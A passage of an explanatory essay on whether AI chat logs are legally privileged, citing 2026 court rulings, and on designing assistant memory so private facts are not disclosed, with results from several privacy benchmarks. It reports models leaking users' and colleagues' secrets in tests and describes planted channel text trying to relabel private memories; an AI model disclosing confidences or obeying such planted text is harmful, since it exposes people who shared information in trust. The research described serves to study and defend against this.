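Conversations between lawyers and their clients meet these conditions fairly easily, but the US Supreme Court did not recognise a psychotherapist's privilege in federal cases until 1996. That case, *Jaffee v. Redmond*, concerned a police officer's counselling sessions after she had fatally shot a man. US states also protect what people tell clergy in confession or when seeking spiritual guidance, though the details vary.

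These privileges depend on the relationship between the speakers, not the subject they discuss. Jonas can probably keep what he tells his therapist about his illness out of evidence, but he has no such right over what he told Maya about it, however clearly he said it was off the record.

### Heppner's 31 documents

Federal prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Before the indictment, when he knew he was the target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on his defence strategy and possible arguments. His lawyers had not suggested this. FBI agents searched his home in November 2025 and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

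Heppner's lawyers claimed privilege, and the government agreed not to read the documents until Judge Rakoff had decided. He ruled against Heppner from the bench on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons in writing on 17 February.

He found at least two of the three conditions for privilege missing. Claude is not an attorney, and he considered that alone enough to defeat the claim. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used this data for training, and might disclose it to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena.

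Rakoff thought the purpose of the exchanges was a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But they had not directed him to use it, so the test was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

In a footnote, Rakoff added that anything Heppner had learned from his lawyers lost its privilege when he typed it into Claude. So if Maya pastes an email from her own lawyer into an assistant and asks for a summary, she may lose a protection she already had, which is more harmful than failing to gain a new one.

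The work-product claim failed on a separate ground. Heppner had prepared the documents on his own, and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed the defendant to use Claude, it might "arguably" have resembled a trained professional acting as a lawyer's agent. The 1961 precedent for this idea, *United States v. Kovel*, involved an accountant employed by a law firm. The National Law Review argues that the ruling depends on the privacy terms and the absence of direction from a lawyer, and that changing either would change the analysis. The lawyer's direction probably matters more, because a business contract that rules out training and disclosure could answer the confidentiality objection but would not make Claude an attorney or an attorney's agent.

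### The courts that found no waiver

On 10 February, the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, Patti decided a dispute in Sohyon Warner's lawsuit against Gilbarco, which she was pursuing without a lawyer. The company wanted everything about her use of AI tools in the case. Patti refused because the request was late, the material was barely relevant at best, and the work-product rule protected it anyway. He held that using ChatGPT had not waived that protection, because such programs are "tools, not persons" and sharing material with them is not sharing it with an adversary. After privately reading the company's reports on its internal investigations, he gave them the same protection.

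On 30 March, Dominguez Braswell (2026) reached a similar result in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a discrimination suit by Archie Morgan, who also had no lawyer. She pointed out that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and that people don't give up all privacy by using email. Users tend to be even more candid with chatbots, so she found it reasonable for them to expect some confidentiality. An opponent was also very unlikely to get Morgan's chats without legal process. Even so, she made him name any AI tool he had given V2X's confidential information, because he had not shown that the name would reveal his strategy.

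In *Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive*, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court privately read a company representative's ChatGPT conversations. According to the law firm Foley, he found in a minute entry of 3 June 2026 that such conversations can be work product under Texas rules and that using ChatGPT did not necessarily waive the protection. He still ordered the company to hand over some pages that did not qualify and to disclose which materials from the lawsuit it had shared with ChatGPT.

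A ruling of 21 October 2026 from the federal court for Southern Florida is more cautious. According to the law firm Crowell (2026), the court in *Fontainebleau v. Botach* refused a defendant's request for blanket protection of its communications with AI platforms. The court accepted that such material can be work product even if no lawyer directed its preparation, but required evidence that the defendant had prepared each document in anticipation of litigation.

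| Case | Date in 2026 | Who used the AI | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | 10 February (written reasons 17 February) | A defendant who had lawyers but acted alone | No privilege and no work product |
| *Warner* | 10 February | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Work product, not waived |
| *Morgan* | 30 March | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Work product can apply and AI use does not automatically waive it |
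| *Tate Group* | 3 June | A company's representative | Most of the chats are work product, not waived |
| *Fontainebleau* | 21 October | A defendant | Work product is possible, document by document |

*Heppner* and *Warner* can both be right because the judges were mostly answering different questions, although headlines presented the rulings as opposites. Rakoff decided that Heppner's chats were not privileged, while Patti decided that Warner had not waived work product. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that Patti did not address attorney-client privilege. In Rakoff's view, Heppner had no work product to waive. Foley describes *Heppner* as holding that sharing material with AI waives work product, but Rakoff made no such finding.

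The judges disagree about whether a party's own notes count as work product if no lawyer asked for them. Dominguez Braswell distinguished *Heppner* partly because it was a criminal case, while the civil rule expressly protects material prepared by a party. That distinction may not hold, because Rakoff also rejected an earlier civil ruling that had protected a party's own material. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* suggests that protection depends on whether the AI user is acting as their own advocate. That test fits the rulings in *Warner* and *Morgan* but not *Tate Group*, since companies generally need a lawyer to appear in court. Baker Donelson counted at least eight opinions on these questions in about four months, none reviewed on appeal.

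Maya is in a weaker position than Warner or Morgan. Nobody has sued her, so she would have to show that she prepared her notes because she expected litigation, not just an awkward meeting. An assistant cannot tell her how a court would decide that.

### How courts and police obtain chats

The government obtained Heppner's chats through a search warrant for his home, so it did not need to ask Anthropic for them. In civil cases, an opponent can request chats from the person who wrote them, as Gilbarco did, or from the provider. Baker Donelson describes *Assini v. Hayward*, in which a court quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for an unrepresented defendant's ChatGPT records. But Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) relays an August Washington Post report on "a growing number of Americans" whose private chats became public in court.

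A no-memory mode does not prevent disclosure while the provider or employer still has a copy, and a court can order a provider to stop deleting. Some people also have a legal reason to keep a record. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, an expert witness's team used GPT-4o to select the documents she should read. The foundation, which had hired her, told the other side that no experimental prompts had been stored. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a judge ruled in November 2026 that the foundation must disclose the prompts used to select documents, because they were part of the basis for her opinions. An assistant that routinely recommended a no-memory mode for legal work would give such a witness bad advice.

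### Airbnb v. Tillman and protective orders

When companies exchange sensitive documents in a lawsuit, the court often issues a protective order that limits what each side may do with them. Violating the order can lead to sanctions, even if nobody outside the case sees the documents.

Airbnb is suing Alan Tillman, who has no lawyer, in a trademark case in Kansas federal court. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes how Tillman kept the case files, including Airbnb's confidential ones, in a folder on his own computer and let OpenAI's Codex agent use it for litigation tasks. The protective order required anyone who intended to submit confidential material to an AI tool to first certify certain safeguards in writing. Tillman had not done so, and he argued that he had not uploaded anything.

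On 2 December 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the agent access to the files counted as submitting them. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, ordered him to move it where his tools could not access it, and made him pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion. She refused to ban him from using AI elsewhere in the case or to strike the filings he had written with its help. Either side may still file objections to the ruling with the district judge.

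The ruling interprets the wording of one order, so it does not establish that access to a folder waives privilege. But it shows why an assistant should not rely on the difference between opening a file and uploading it. Tillman conceded that the program had reviewed an expert's report.

One safeguard was that Tillman could delete all the confidential information from the AI tool. He told Airbnb that he could erase his own folder and saved outputs but could not independently certify what happened in the provider's retention and backup systems. Few users could certify that, so an assistant asked to help with such a certificate should distinguish the memories it can delete from the copies only the provider controls.

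The clause came from an optional paragraph in a model order, published with the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders*. The model order also defines "copies" to include summaries and descriptions that contain confidential information, which would cover an assistant's derived memories. Each copy must carry a confidentiality marking, and the recipient of the documents must return or destroy the copies when the case ends. The recipient may use the information only for that lawsuit, unless the parties agree to include related ones. An assistant that merged one of these documents into a general profile of its user could break all three rules.

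The order in *Morgan* is stricter about providers. It bars the parties from putting confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids training on the information, prohibits most disclosure of it, and guarantees deletion on request. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that this excludes most free and cheap tools and disadvantages people without lawyers. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, according to Baker Donelson, the court went further and barred the use of open AI tools even for non-confidential material received from the other side, partly because retrieving data is impractical once a model has trained on it.

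### Recording a talk with a lawyer

Maya's assistant normally joins her calls, so it might also record her call with the company's lawyer. The New York City Bar Association's ethics committee considered such recordings in Formal Opinion 2025-6, issued on 22 December 2025. The opinion is advisory and interprets New York's rules for lawyers.

NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6 requires lawyers to get a client's consent before using AI to record their conversation, although New York law generally allows recording with one party's consent. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Is Your AI Meeting Assistant an Ethics Violation Waiting to Happen* (2026) explains that clients expect lawyers to take notes, but a verbatim recording can change how people speak. Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6* says lawyers need consent even if the system deletes the audio after transcribing it. Lawyers must also check any transcript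 or summary before relying on it, and consider where the provider stores the data and whether it uses the data to train AI.

When the client does the recording, the lawyer has much less control. The lawyer can ask the client not to record, agree in advance that an AI summary will not count against the lawyer unless the client promptly shares it for correction, and warn about the risks to confidentiality and privilege. Ezel presents these as options, none of them a complete solution. 2Civility's *When AI Notetakers Enter Your Client Meetings*, from an Illinois commission on lawyers' professionalism, describes the warning as a duty. Under either reading, the assistant should stay out of calls with lawyers unless the lawyer and everyone else on the call have agreed.

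Keeping the assistant out has drawbacks. 2Civility points out that a transcript can help clients who are deaf or have trouble with the language. A recording can also help a client prove later that they acted on a lawyer's advice. The lawyer can weigh these benefits and choose a suitable tool, but if an assistant joins automatically, nobody in the conversation gets to make that choice.

### The proposal for an AI privilege

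Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called in 2025 for something like an "AI privilege" and compared talking to an AI with talking to a lawyer or doctor. OpenAI was then fighting demands for users' chats in copyright litigation. A privilege could protect users and also help the company resist such demands.

A good argument for the idea, independent of OpenAI's interests, is that people who can afford a lawyer can discuss a legal problem in confidence, while people who can't may have only a chatbot. Dominguez Braswell observed that AI may, for the first time, make it feasible for ordinary people to act as their own advocates. She also noted that chatbots simulate empathy and foster trust, and that people often confide in them without understanding what happens to the information.

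The law professor Ira Robbins opposes an AI privilege. In a passage that Rakoff quotes, he argues that all recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and, unlike a chatbot, can face discipline.

Wigmore's second condition is also hard to meet because people already confide in chatbots without a privilege, as the survey by Tran and colleagues found. Supporters of a privilege could reply that people still hold back whatever might hurt them in court, which the survey did not measure. The fourth condition is harder to satisfy. A privilege for every AI conversation would cover a huge range of ordinary work, and courts could lose evidence they would have gotten if the same person had used a notebook or a search engine.

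The narrower protections already emerging seem easier to defend. An AI tool that a lawyer directs could be covered by the lawyer's privilege, and people preparing their own lawsuits could rely on work-product protection. Neither would cover someone who asks a chatbot about a legal problem before there is a lawyer or a lawsuit, and a legislature might reasonably want to protect that person. Even a broad privilege would not settle what Maya's assistant may tell Priya, because privileges limit what courts can compel, not what an assistant volunteers.

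### Helping Maya prepare

Maya's request mentions a complaint and a lawyer but contains no damaging details yet. This is the best moment for a warning, because the assistant can't undo what she types next. It could write:

"Before you tell me what happened, you should know that this chat may not be legally protected. Your employer may be able to read it, and a court could order someone to hand it over. The company's lawyer works for the company, so you may want to talk to your own lawyer before using me for this."

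The last sentence matters because any privilege in Maya's talk with the company's lawyer would normally belong to the company, which could waive it later even if that hurt her. If she hires her own lawyer, she should not prepare for those meetings on her employer's account, because the employer's access could undermine any claim of confidentiality.

The assistant should give this warning once for each matter, because people would soon ignore one that appeared whenever they mentioned a contract or a parking fine. It should also adapt the warning for someone already in a lawsuit without a lawyer. Telling Warner that nothing was protected would have been wrong and might have kept her from getting help.

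The assistant should not promise that a conversation is privileged. Baker Donelson describes *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, in which a plaintiff without a lawyer kept ChatGPT open during her deposition and claimed attorney-client privilege when asked whether she was feeding it the questions. The court told her there was no privilege without an attorney. An assistant that labeled its answers "privileged and confidential" would encourage the same mistake.

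Maya can get help without describing the incident. The assistant can explain how workplace investigations usually proceed and suggest questions for the lawyer, such as whom the lawyer represents and who will see the notes. If she wants help with the facts, the assistant should suggest that she ask her lawyer first, so the lawyer can choose the tool and direct the work in writing before it starts. Under Rakoff's reasoning, privilege might cover work done this way.

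If Maya goes ahead, the assistant should keep everything about the complaint in a separate memory that other tasks cannot search. Suppose the person who complained is on her team. If the assistant mentioned Maya's notes in the shared channel, it would reveal them to an opponent, which could waive work-product protection as well as privilege. If Maya later asked for help with that person's performance review, an assistant that drew on the complaint could make the review harsher and give the employee evidence of retaliation.

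The assistant should also keep outside memories out of its work on the complaint unless Maya selects them. If it searched its general memory while helping her, it might add Jonas's depression to her notes as an explanation for tension in the team. A court could then order Maya to produce the notes, and Jonas's secret would reach strangers through a dispute that had nothing to do with him. The assistant should also have no access to folders of legal documents unless her lawyer has approved it. Maya will have to repeat some background, but that is a small inconvenience compared with these risks.

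When material may be privileged, the assistant can follow the model of the government's handling of Heppner's documents: set the material aside, stop using it and ask the responsible lawyer. The assistant should not decide by itself whether the material is privileged, because it could wrongly withhold evidence that a court is entitled to see or release something that can't be made secret again.

The assistant can help that lawyer by recording when Maya made each note, why she made it, whether a lawyer had asked for it and which files the assistant used. *Fontainebleau* shows that a court may want such evidence for every document, and *Tate Group* shows that it may ask what a party shared with the tool. The record should stay inside the separate memory, since an entry such as "notes on the complaint against Maya" would reveal the complaint to her team. When the matter ends, a lawyer should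 decide whether to keep or destroy that memory, because the assistant cannot reliably tell whether another case still needs it.

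## Deciding which memories to use, and in front of whom

A separate memory for the complaint keeps it out of Maya's other work, but she needs most of her assistant's memories in more than one setting. Jonas's possible resignation belongs in her private planning but not in the team's channel. So for each answer, the assistant has to choose memories that suit the people who will read it.

A fixed rule should filter memories before the model reads them and judges what to say, because a model cannot repeat something it has not read.

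### The audience rule

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes labelling each memory with the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. If Aud(F) is the audience of a memory F, and V is the set of people who can see the current conversation, the system gives F to the model only if:

V ⊆ Aud(F)

The assistant may use a fact only if everyone who can see the conversation was present when it learned that fact. The assistant's owner always counts as having been present, and public facts can be used in front of anyone. If the assistant cannot establish who can see the conversation, it treats the conversation as public and uses only public facts.

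The audience of Jonas's remark is Maya and Jonas. The table applies the rule to five later conversations.

| Conversation | Who can see it | Can the model read Jonas's remark? |
|---|---|---|
| Maya plans cover alone | Maya | Yes |
| Maya and Jonas talk again | Maya, Jonas | Yes |
| Maya and Priya meet | Maya, Priya | No |
| Priya asks who might leave, in the shared channel | Maya, Priya, Jonas, the rest of the team | No |
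| An unidentified caller joins Maya's call | Possibly anyone | No |

If everyone in a group belonged to the audience, so did everyone in any smaller group drawn from it. Adding a viewer can therefore reduce what the assistant may use but never expand it. When Maya is alone, she can use everything. The assistant can use a fact from a team meeting in a later one-on-one with anyone who attended, which it could not do if it kept a separate memory for each channel.

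The rule also limits the damage from planted text, because the system takes the label from the list of participants and ignores the text's content. If someone wrote in the channel that Jonas's private remarks were cleared for general use, his remark would keep its old label. The false message could still mislead the people in the channel.

Checking who will read an answer is safer than checking who asked the question. Johnson and colleagues' ownership filter would stop Priya from retrieving Jonas's remark. But if Maya asked about next quarter's staffing in the shared channel, the filter would let her private memories through, and the whole team would read the answer. If the channel keeps its history, people who join next month can read it too. Liu counts the participants present at the time, but a cautious designer might also count everyone who could later open the history.

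Some systems instead filter the finished answer, after the model has read the secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* found that a memory can shape a text that never mentions it. A filter that looks for the secret's words would miss that influence.

When Priya asks her question, the assistant can use whatever the whole channel already knows and, under a standing rule, refer her to each person's manager. It should decline without implying that nobody plans to leave. The model could easily make that mistake, because it cannot tell a withheld memory from one that never existed. Liu's system deliberately returns the same "not found" result in both cases when it looks up a person or thing by name.

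### Tests of the rule

Liu tested an implementation on 79 synthetic scenarios. In some, people pressed the assistant for facts from conversations they had not attended. Others contained planted text or contradictory evidence about who was present. In every scenario, the model's context included all the permitted facts and no forbidden ones. The system fell back to public facts in all 16 scenarios that required it.

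This shows that the software followed the rule in those scenarios. It does not measure how often a determined attacker would succeed. Liu acknowledges that the result holds by construction, since the rule is a simple membership test. The comparison system let in a forbidden fact every time, also by construction, because it ignored audiences. The rule also depends on the messaging service naming the participants correctly. If Priya were sitting beside Maya at the same laptop, the system would detect only Maya.

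*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) gives better evidence of how the rule affects retrieval, from a larger test on 10,000 generated histories of conversations among several people. Ordinary retrieval by relevance put forbidden facts into 82% of the contexts it assembled, while the audience rule never did. The rule also made the assistant better at finding facts it was allowed to use. The share of the needed evidence that appeared in the first five retrieved memories was 30 percentage points higher, because forbidden memories no longer took up places in the list.

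The follow-up also applies the rule to memories derived from other memories. If the system cannot split a summary, it can share it only with people who belong to every source's audience. If the system merges Jonas's remark with notes from a team meeting, only Maya and Jonas belong to both audiences, so the summary stays between them. If the system does not know where all the material came from, it does not create the summary.

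Sharing a memory with more people requires explicit permission for that particular memory. Jonas might let Maya repeat the remark to Priya and, separately, to Helen in human resources. The system records these as two distinct audiences. Maya's assistant could use the remark with either woman, but not in a meeting with both, where each would learn that the other knew.

### Where the rule falls short

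Suppose Maya asks the assistant to draft a staffing update for Priya. Maya is the only viewer, so the model receives every memory. The draft can reveal Jonas's plans, as it can in a personalised temporary chat. Liu explicitly excludes the safety of such actions from the guarantee.

The assistant could avoid this by treating Priya, the intended reader, as a viewer from the start and drafting only from what she was also present for. If Maya chose the recipient later, the assistant could show Maya which sentences came from memories that Priya isn't allowed to see. To do that, it would need to record which memories it used for each sentence. It still couldn't control whom Priya forwards the message to.

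The rule also cannot handle a request like "do not name me". If this was all Jonas wanted, Maya could tell Priya that somebody may leave, but the rule withholds the whole memory from any conversation that includes Priya. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a more flexible condition for memory shared among many users and their agents:

Aud(e) ⊆ G(e) ∩ D(e)

Here G(e) is the set of users and agents for whom an entry e is valid, and D(e) is the set who can see it without exposing the person it came from. An entry saying that someone may leave could safely be shown to Priya if it came from a department of 200, but perhaps not if it came from Jonas's small team. Somebody therefore has to judge how easily the entry could identify its source, whereas Liu's rule needs only a list of names.

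Facts that people learn separately cause a different problem. Suppose Jonas tells Priya about his plans, and she then discusses them with Maya on a call that the assistant joins. The assistant now has one memory whose audience is Maya and Jonas, and another whose audience is Maya and Priya. It can use the second when Maya and Priya talk again. If all three meet, it can use neither, even though they all know about the plans. Liu accepts this because combining the audiences would require the system to interpret what people said, and it could wrongly treat two similar remarks as the same fact.

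The same strictness applies to facts that nobody meant to keep private. If Jonas mentions on a one-on-one call that the product launch has moved to Thursday, the assistant cannot tell Priya the new date unless somebody gives permission or the assistant also hears the date in a conversation that includes her. An assistant that joins many one-on-one calls would often seem ignorant. Maya could give standing permission for project dates, but the system would then have to recognise which remarks are only about dates.

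Finally, the rule, like Nissenbaum's five parameters, doesn't cover what people will do with the information. The model has to use its own judgement when Maya asks in private for help arguing against Jonas's promotion, as it does with any draft whose reader the system hasn't counted as part of the audience.

### Measuring a model's judgement

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this judgement with ten invented people, each with about 147 stored facts on subjects such as health, money, housing and relationships. The model had to write about 46 messages for each person, such as a loan application to a bank or a description of symptoms for an emergency room. Each time, it received all of that person's facts and had to choose which to include.

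Each person had about 7,000 pairs of facts and tasks, too many to label by hand, so GPT-5 decided what each message should contain. It judged every pair ten times from each of three viewpoints: a person who guards their privacy closely, a pragmatist and someone unconcerned about privacy. The team kept a label only if all the judgements agreed. An average task had about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold. More than a third of the facts were left unlabelled and excluded from the scores, which limits the test to fairly clear cases. The standard is still GPT-5's opinion of what people would want, and GPT-5 was also one of the models being tested.

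The main measure, Violation@n, can be written as:

Violation@n = average over facts a of max R(y, a)

R(y, a) is 1 if message y reveals fact a and 0 otherwise. The maximum covers n attempts at every task for which the fact should stay private, so revealing it even once counts as a violation for that fact. A model with a 5% chance of revealing a fact in each attempt at one task has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of revealing it at least once in five attempts. The other measure, completeness, is the share of the necessary facts that a message includes.

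| Model | Violation@5 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-5 wrongly revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40 tasks. When the team ran each task five times, the figure reached 25.1%. This means that a quarter of the facts that needed protection in some setting appeared at least once in a setting where they didn't belong, not that a quarter of the messages contained a leak. This measure suits confidences because a single leak is enough for Priya to learn Jonas's secret.

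These models are all out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the kinds of mistakes they made are still useful to know. GPT-5 often chose the right subject but included too much detail. When writing to a financial aid office, it shared 82% of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14% of those it should have withheld. Violations also rose when memory held more inappropriate facts, even though the number of useful facts stayed the same. Carefully screening what enters memory therefore makes the model's later decisions easier.

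### Why privacy prompts fail in one study and help in another

Mireshghallah and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with three prompts. The strictest instruction was to put privacy above everything else and include only what was strictly required. Stricter prompts reduced violations, but GPT-5 also left out more of the facts it needed. The team concluded that such prompts do not solve the problem.

Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful result in *PrivacyBench*. They generated four communities with 48 people in total and nearly 32,000 documents, including private chats, emails and purchase histories, and listed who was allowed to know each secret. In an example much like Jonas's case, a user privately discusses resigning and later asks an assistant to write to a manager about future goals, and the assistant's draft announces the new job.

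In the test, another model posed as someone the user knew and chatted with the assistant for up to ten rounds, either asking about the secret directly or steering the conversation towards it. Across five models, assistants with an ordinary prompt leaked secrets in 15.80% of conversations. Adding an instruction to protect the user's secrets reduced this to 5.12%. It also reduced how often the assistants withheld secrets from people who were allowed to know them, from 36% of conversations to 28%.

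These findings are compatible. In both studies, privacy prompts reduced disclosures, at least on average, but useful sharing fell only in *CIMemories*. The difference probably comes from what the model had to decide. In *PrivacyBench*, it usually had one secret and one person to consider, and the stored conversations could show whom the user had told. A *CIMemories* profile lists facts, such as the user's mild hypertension, without the conditions under which the user shared them. The model had to select about 7 facts and leave out 84 in a single message, and an instruction to leave out private information doesn't specify which facts those are.

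The scoring matters too. *PrivacyBench* counted a leak only when the assistant revealed a secret explicitly and completely, while *CIMemories* added up leaks over dozens of tasks and repeated attempts. Neither study tested its prompts under the other's conditions, so it is unclear how much of the difference each factor explains.

Even in *PrivacyBench*, prompting was unreliable. One model, Kimi K2, leaked more often under direct questioning with the privacy prompt (18.13%) than without it (14.58%). The prompt also had almost no effect on retrieval, which in about 62% of conversational turns still fetched secrets that the other person was not allowed to know. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues separately asked the models whether chat excerpts contained anything sensitive, the models identified nearly every secret. Their mistakes therefore came mostly from using secrets they could identify. An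 audience rule would keep many of those secrets from reaching the model.

### What late-2026 models reveal indirectly

Newer models are much better at following a privacy prompt. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave five late-2026 models the memories of invented users. Most of the memories were ordinary, but three records pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, a religion or financial distress. The models then replied to routine requests about hotels, flights, meals and meetings, all of which they could answer properly without using the sensitive records.

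A separate model read each reply and had up to three guesses at the writer's private attributes. To allow for lucky guesses, the team subtracted the rate at which the model guessed the same attribute when replies were written without the sensitive records. A case counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed the attribute. Each table cell shows the result with an ordinary prompt, then with a privacy prompt.

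| Model | Attribute stated outright | Attribute guessed from the reply | Tasks completed properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% → 0.0% | 40.8% → 25.2% | 95.1% → 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% → 0.9% | 26.1% → 16.2% | 90.9% → 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% → 0.0% | 19.4% → 16.3% | 92.0% → 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% → 2.9% | 55.7% → 27.4% | 97.5% → 96.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% → 14.7% | 61.3% → 37.4% | 97.1% → 94.8% |

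For the first three models, the privacy prompt nearly eliminated explicit disclosure and had little effect on the quality of the work. The conflict between privacy and usefulness seen in *CIMemories* was therefore much weaker here. But this was an easier test of choosing which memories to use, because the models had one sensitive attribute per user to handle instead of dozens of facts to sort.

The remaining leaks came mostly from attempts to help. A model that knew about a user's diabetes asked a hotel for a small fridge for temperature-sensitive medication. Other models requested meals with less salt or a quiet room with blackout curtains. In a staffing plan for Priya, a recommendation to give Jonas only short projects might be a similar clue.

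Removing the attribute's name from memory did not help. With the privacy prompt, the guessing model's first guess was right in 21.0% of cases when GPT-6.1 Sol had the full records, and in 20.6% when it had the records without the name. A plain statement such as "The person has type 1 diabetes" lowered this to 14.0%, probably because it contained fewer details to act on. Leaving out the word "depression" would protect Jonas very little if Maya's assistant still stored the times of his therapy appointments.

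Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason did not solve the problem either. Explicit disclosure with the ordinary prompt fell from 18.1% at low effort to 4.9% at high effort, but the rate of correct first guesses with the privacy prompt stayed between 21% and 25%.

These figures probably overstate what a busy hotel clerk would notice, since the guessing model was used only to look for private attributes. Priya would read more closely because she wants to know who might leave. Huang and colleagues suggest asking for what the user needs without giving the reason, for example whether the room has a fridge. If a reply could still reveal something sensitive, the assistant should explain the risk to the user and get approval before sending it. In Jonas's case, Maya's approval would not be enough, because the secret is his.

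### Group conversations

Priya asks her question in front of the whole team, which makes the model's decision harder. For *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote 562 workplace group chats in which an assistant speaks for one employee. The assistant's memories include notes from that employee's private talks with colleagues. Each chat ends with a legitimate question, often about scheduling, travel or performance, that a careless assistant could answer by revealing something private.

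The team isolated the effect of the group by giving models the same material in two versions, one where only the person who asked would see the reply and one where everyone in the chat would. Both versions stated who should not learn the sensitive information. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14.2% of the private replies and 26.7% of the group replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 9.9% to 23.5%. Of the seven models, only Llama 3.1 8B did not leak more often in groups, and it leaked in more than 60% of cases in both versions.

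Newer models have replaced GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the difference between the two versions is more informative than the rates. With 12 readers and 5 private facts, the model must get 60 combinations right, and one mistake exposes a fact to someone who should not have it. Ruzzetti and colleagues found that existing defences only partly reduced these leaks and made the answers less useful. The audience rule avoids this difficulty because a computer can compare two lists of names as reliably for 200 people as for 2.

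### Secrets assembled from harmless entries

Some secrets emerge only when several memories are combined. A user might ask an assistant to note the date of an appointment, then mention its booking code in another conversation. Later, the user finds a public directory showing that the code refers to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Together, the three entries reveal that the user is going to counselling, as well as where and when.

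*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a test made up of 288 invented cases of this kind. Three models checked that no single session revealed the secret, and at least two of them had to recover it from the full history. Six memory systems then processed the sessions in order. The language model Qwen3.5-9B used the retrieved memories to complete an ordinary task that did not require the secret, with instructions not to volunteer private facts. A case counted as disclosed if at least two of three answers linked the user to the sensitive service or attribute, the place and the date.

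| Memory system | Cases disclosed | Attempts in which all the details reached the model | Disclosure rate in those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 5.9% | 60.2% | 13.8% |
| MemoryBank | 8.7% | 98.4% | 10.8% |
| Mem0 | 9.4% | 64.8% | 14.1% |
| SimpleMem | 9.4% | 81.5% | 11.8% |
| MemGPT | 11.1% | 100.0% | 10.8% |
| A-Mem | 13.9% | 100.0% | 14.4% |
| Full history, no memory system | 22.9% | 100.0% | 22.9% |

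LangMem has the best result in the first column, mostly because it lost information. When all the details did reach the model, it disclosed the secret about as often with LangMem as with A-Mem. The memory systems generally did better than giving the model the full history, but with each one the model disclosed some secrets that it did not reveal when it read the original conversations. This happened in 15 cases with A-Mem. Six other models had disclosure rates between 0.7% and 20.1% across the memory systems, but these models were all fairly small, so leading commercial assistants may behave differently.

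The audience rule cannot single out a harmful combination of entries. In MemJoin, the user shares everything with the assistant alone, and the answer often goes to an outsider, such as a letting agent. If the system counts the outsider as a viewer, it blocks all the private entries, including those that would help with the task. If it counts only the user, it admits every entry, and the model can combine them.

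Liu's rule for derived memories helps only when at least one of the entries was private, because the summary then inherits the narrower audience. If the whole team knew about Jonas's free Tuesdays and his question about handing over projects, the rule would let the assistant use both facts to tell Priya that he seems to be leaving. That would not repeat anything he said in confidence, but it would make the inference for everyone in the channel. A standing instruction not to speculate about colleagues' health or plans to leave would cover this case.

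MemJoin also shows that any filter that works before storage, including FENCE, might catch an entry on a sensitive subject but cannot recognise a secret that depends on a later conversation. The system therefore has to check again when it merges entries and when it retrieves several together.

Yang and colleagues compared several ways to reduce disclosure. A stronger privacy instruction reduced it from 11.1% to 5.9% of cases with MemGPT, but only from 13.9% to 13.2% with A-Mem. Replacing the names and codes that linked the entries reduced disclosure more, to 1.4% with MemGPT and 5.6% with A-Mem. However, the replacements made answers less helpful on tasks that depended on the content of the memories, because the model needed some of the same links. Retrieving only one memory at a time eliminated disclosure but reduced task completion with A-Mem from 20.1% to 13.2%.

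A separate model that checked each answer before release reduced disclosure to almost zero in both systems, though it had the advantage that the team told it what each task permitted. Maya's assistant could provide similar information by telling the checker who will read the answer. A check at this stage is too late to keep a secret from the model that wrote the answer, but it can catch conclusions which that model drew from entries it was allowed to read.

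### Dividing memory by subject

Another way to limit harmful combinations is to sort memories by subject, so that the model is less likely to bring up the user's health when answering a question about work. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models mix subjects inappropriately. It gave 18 models 200 questions, each with a set of memories that included irrelevant ones from other parts of the user's life. A model failed a question if an irrelevant memory clearly distorted at least one of its three answers. The median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3.

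The researchers used a search procedure to find questions that made models fail, so 53% does not represent ordinary use. The answers went to the users themselves, so a failure did not necessarily disclose anything to someone else. It could if Maya were sharing her screen or pasted the answer into the team's channel.

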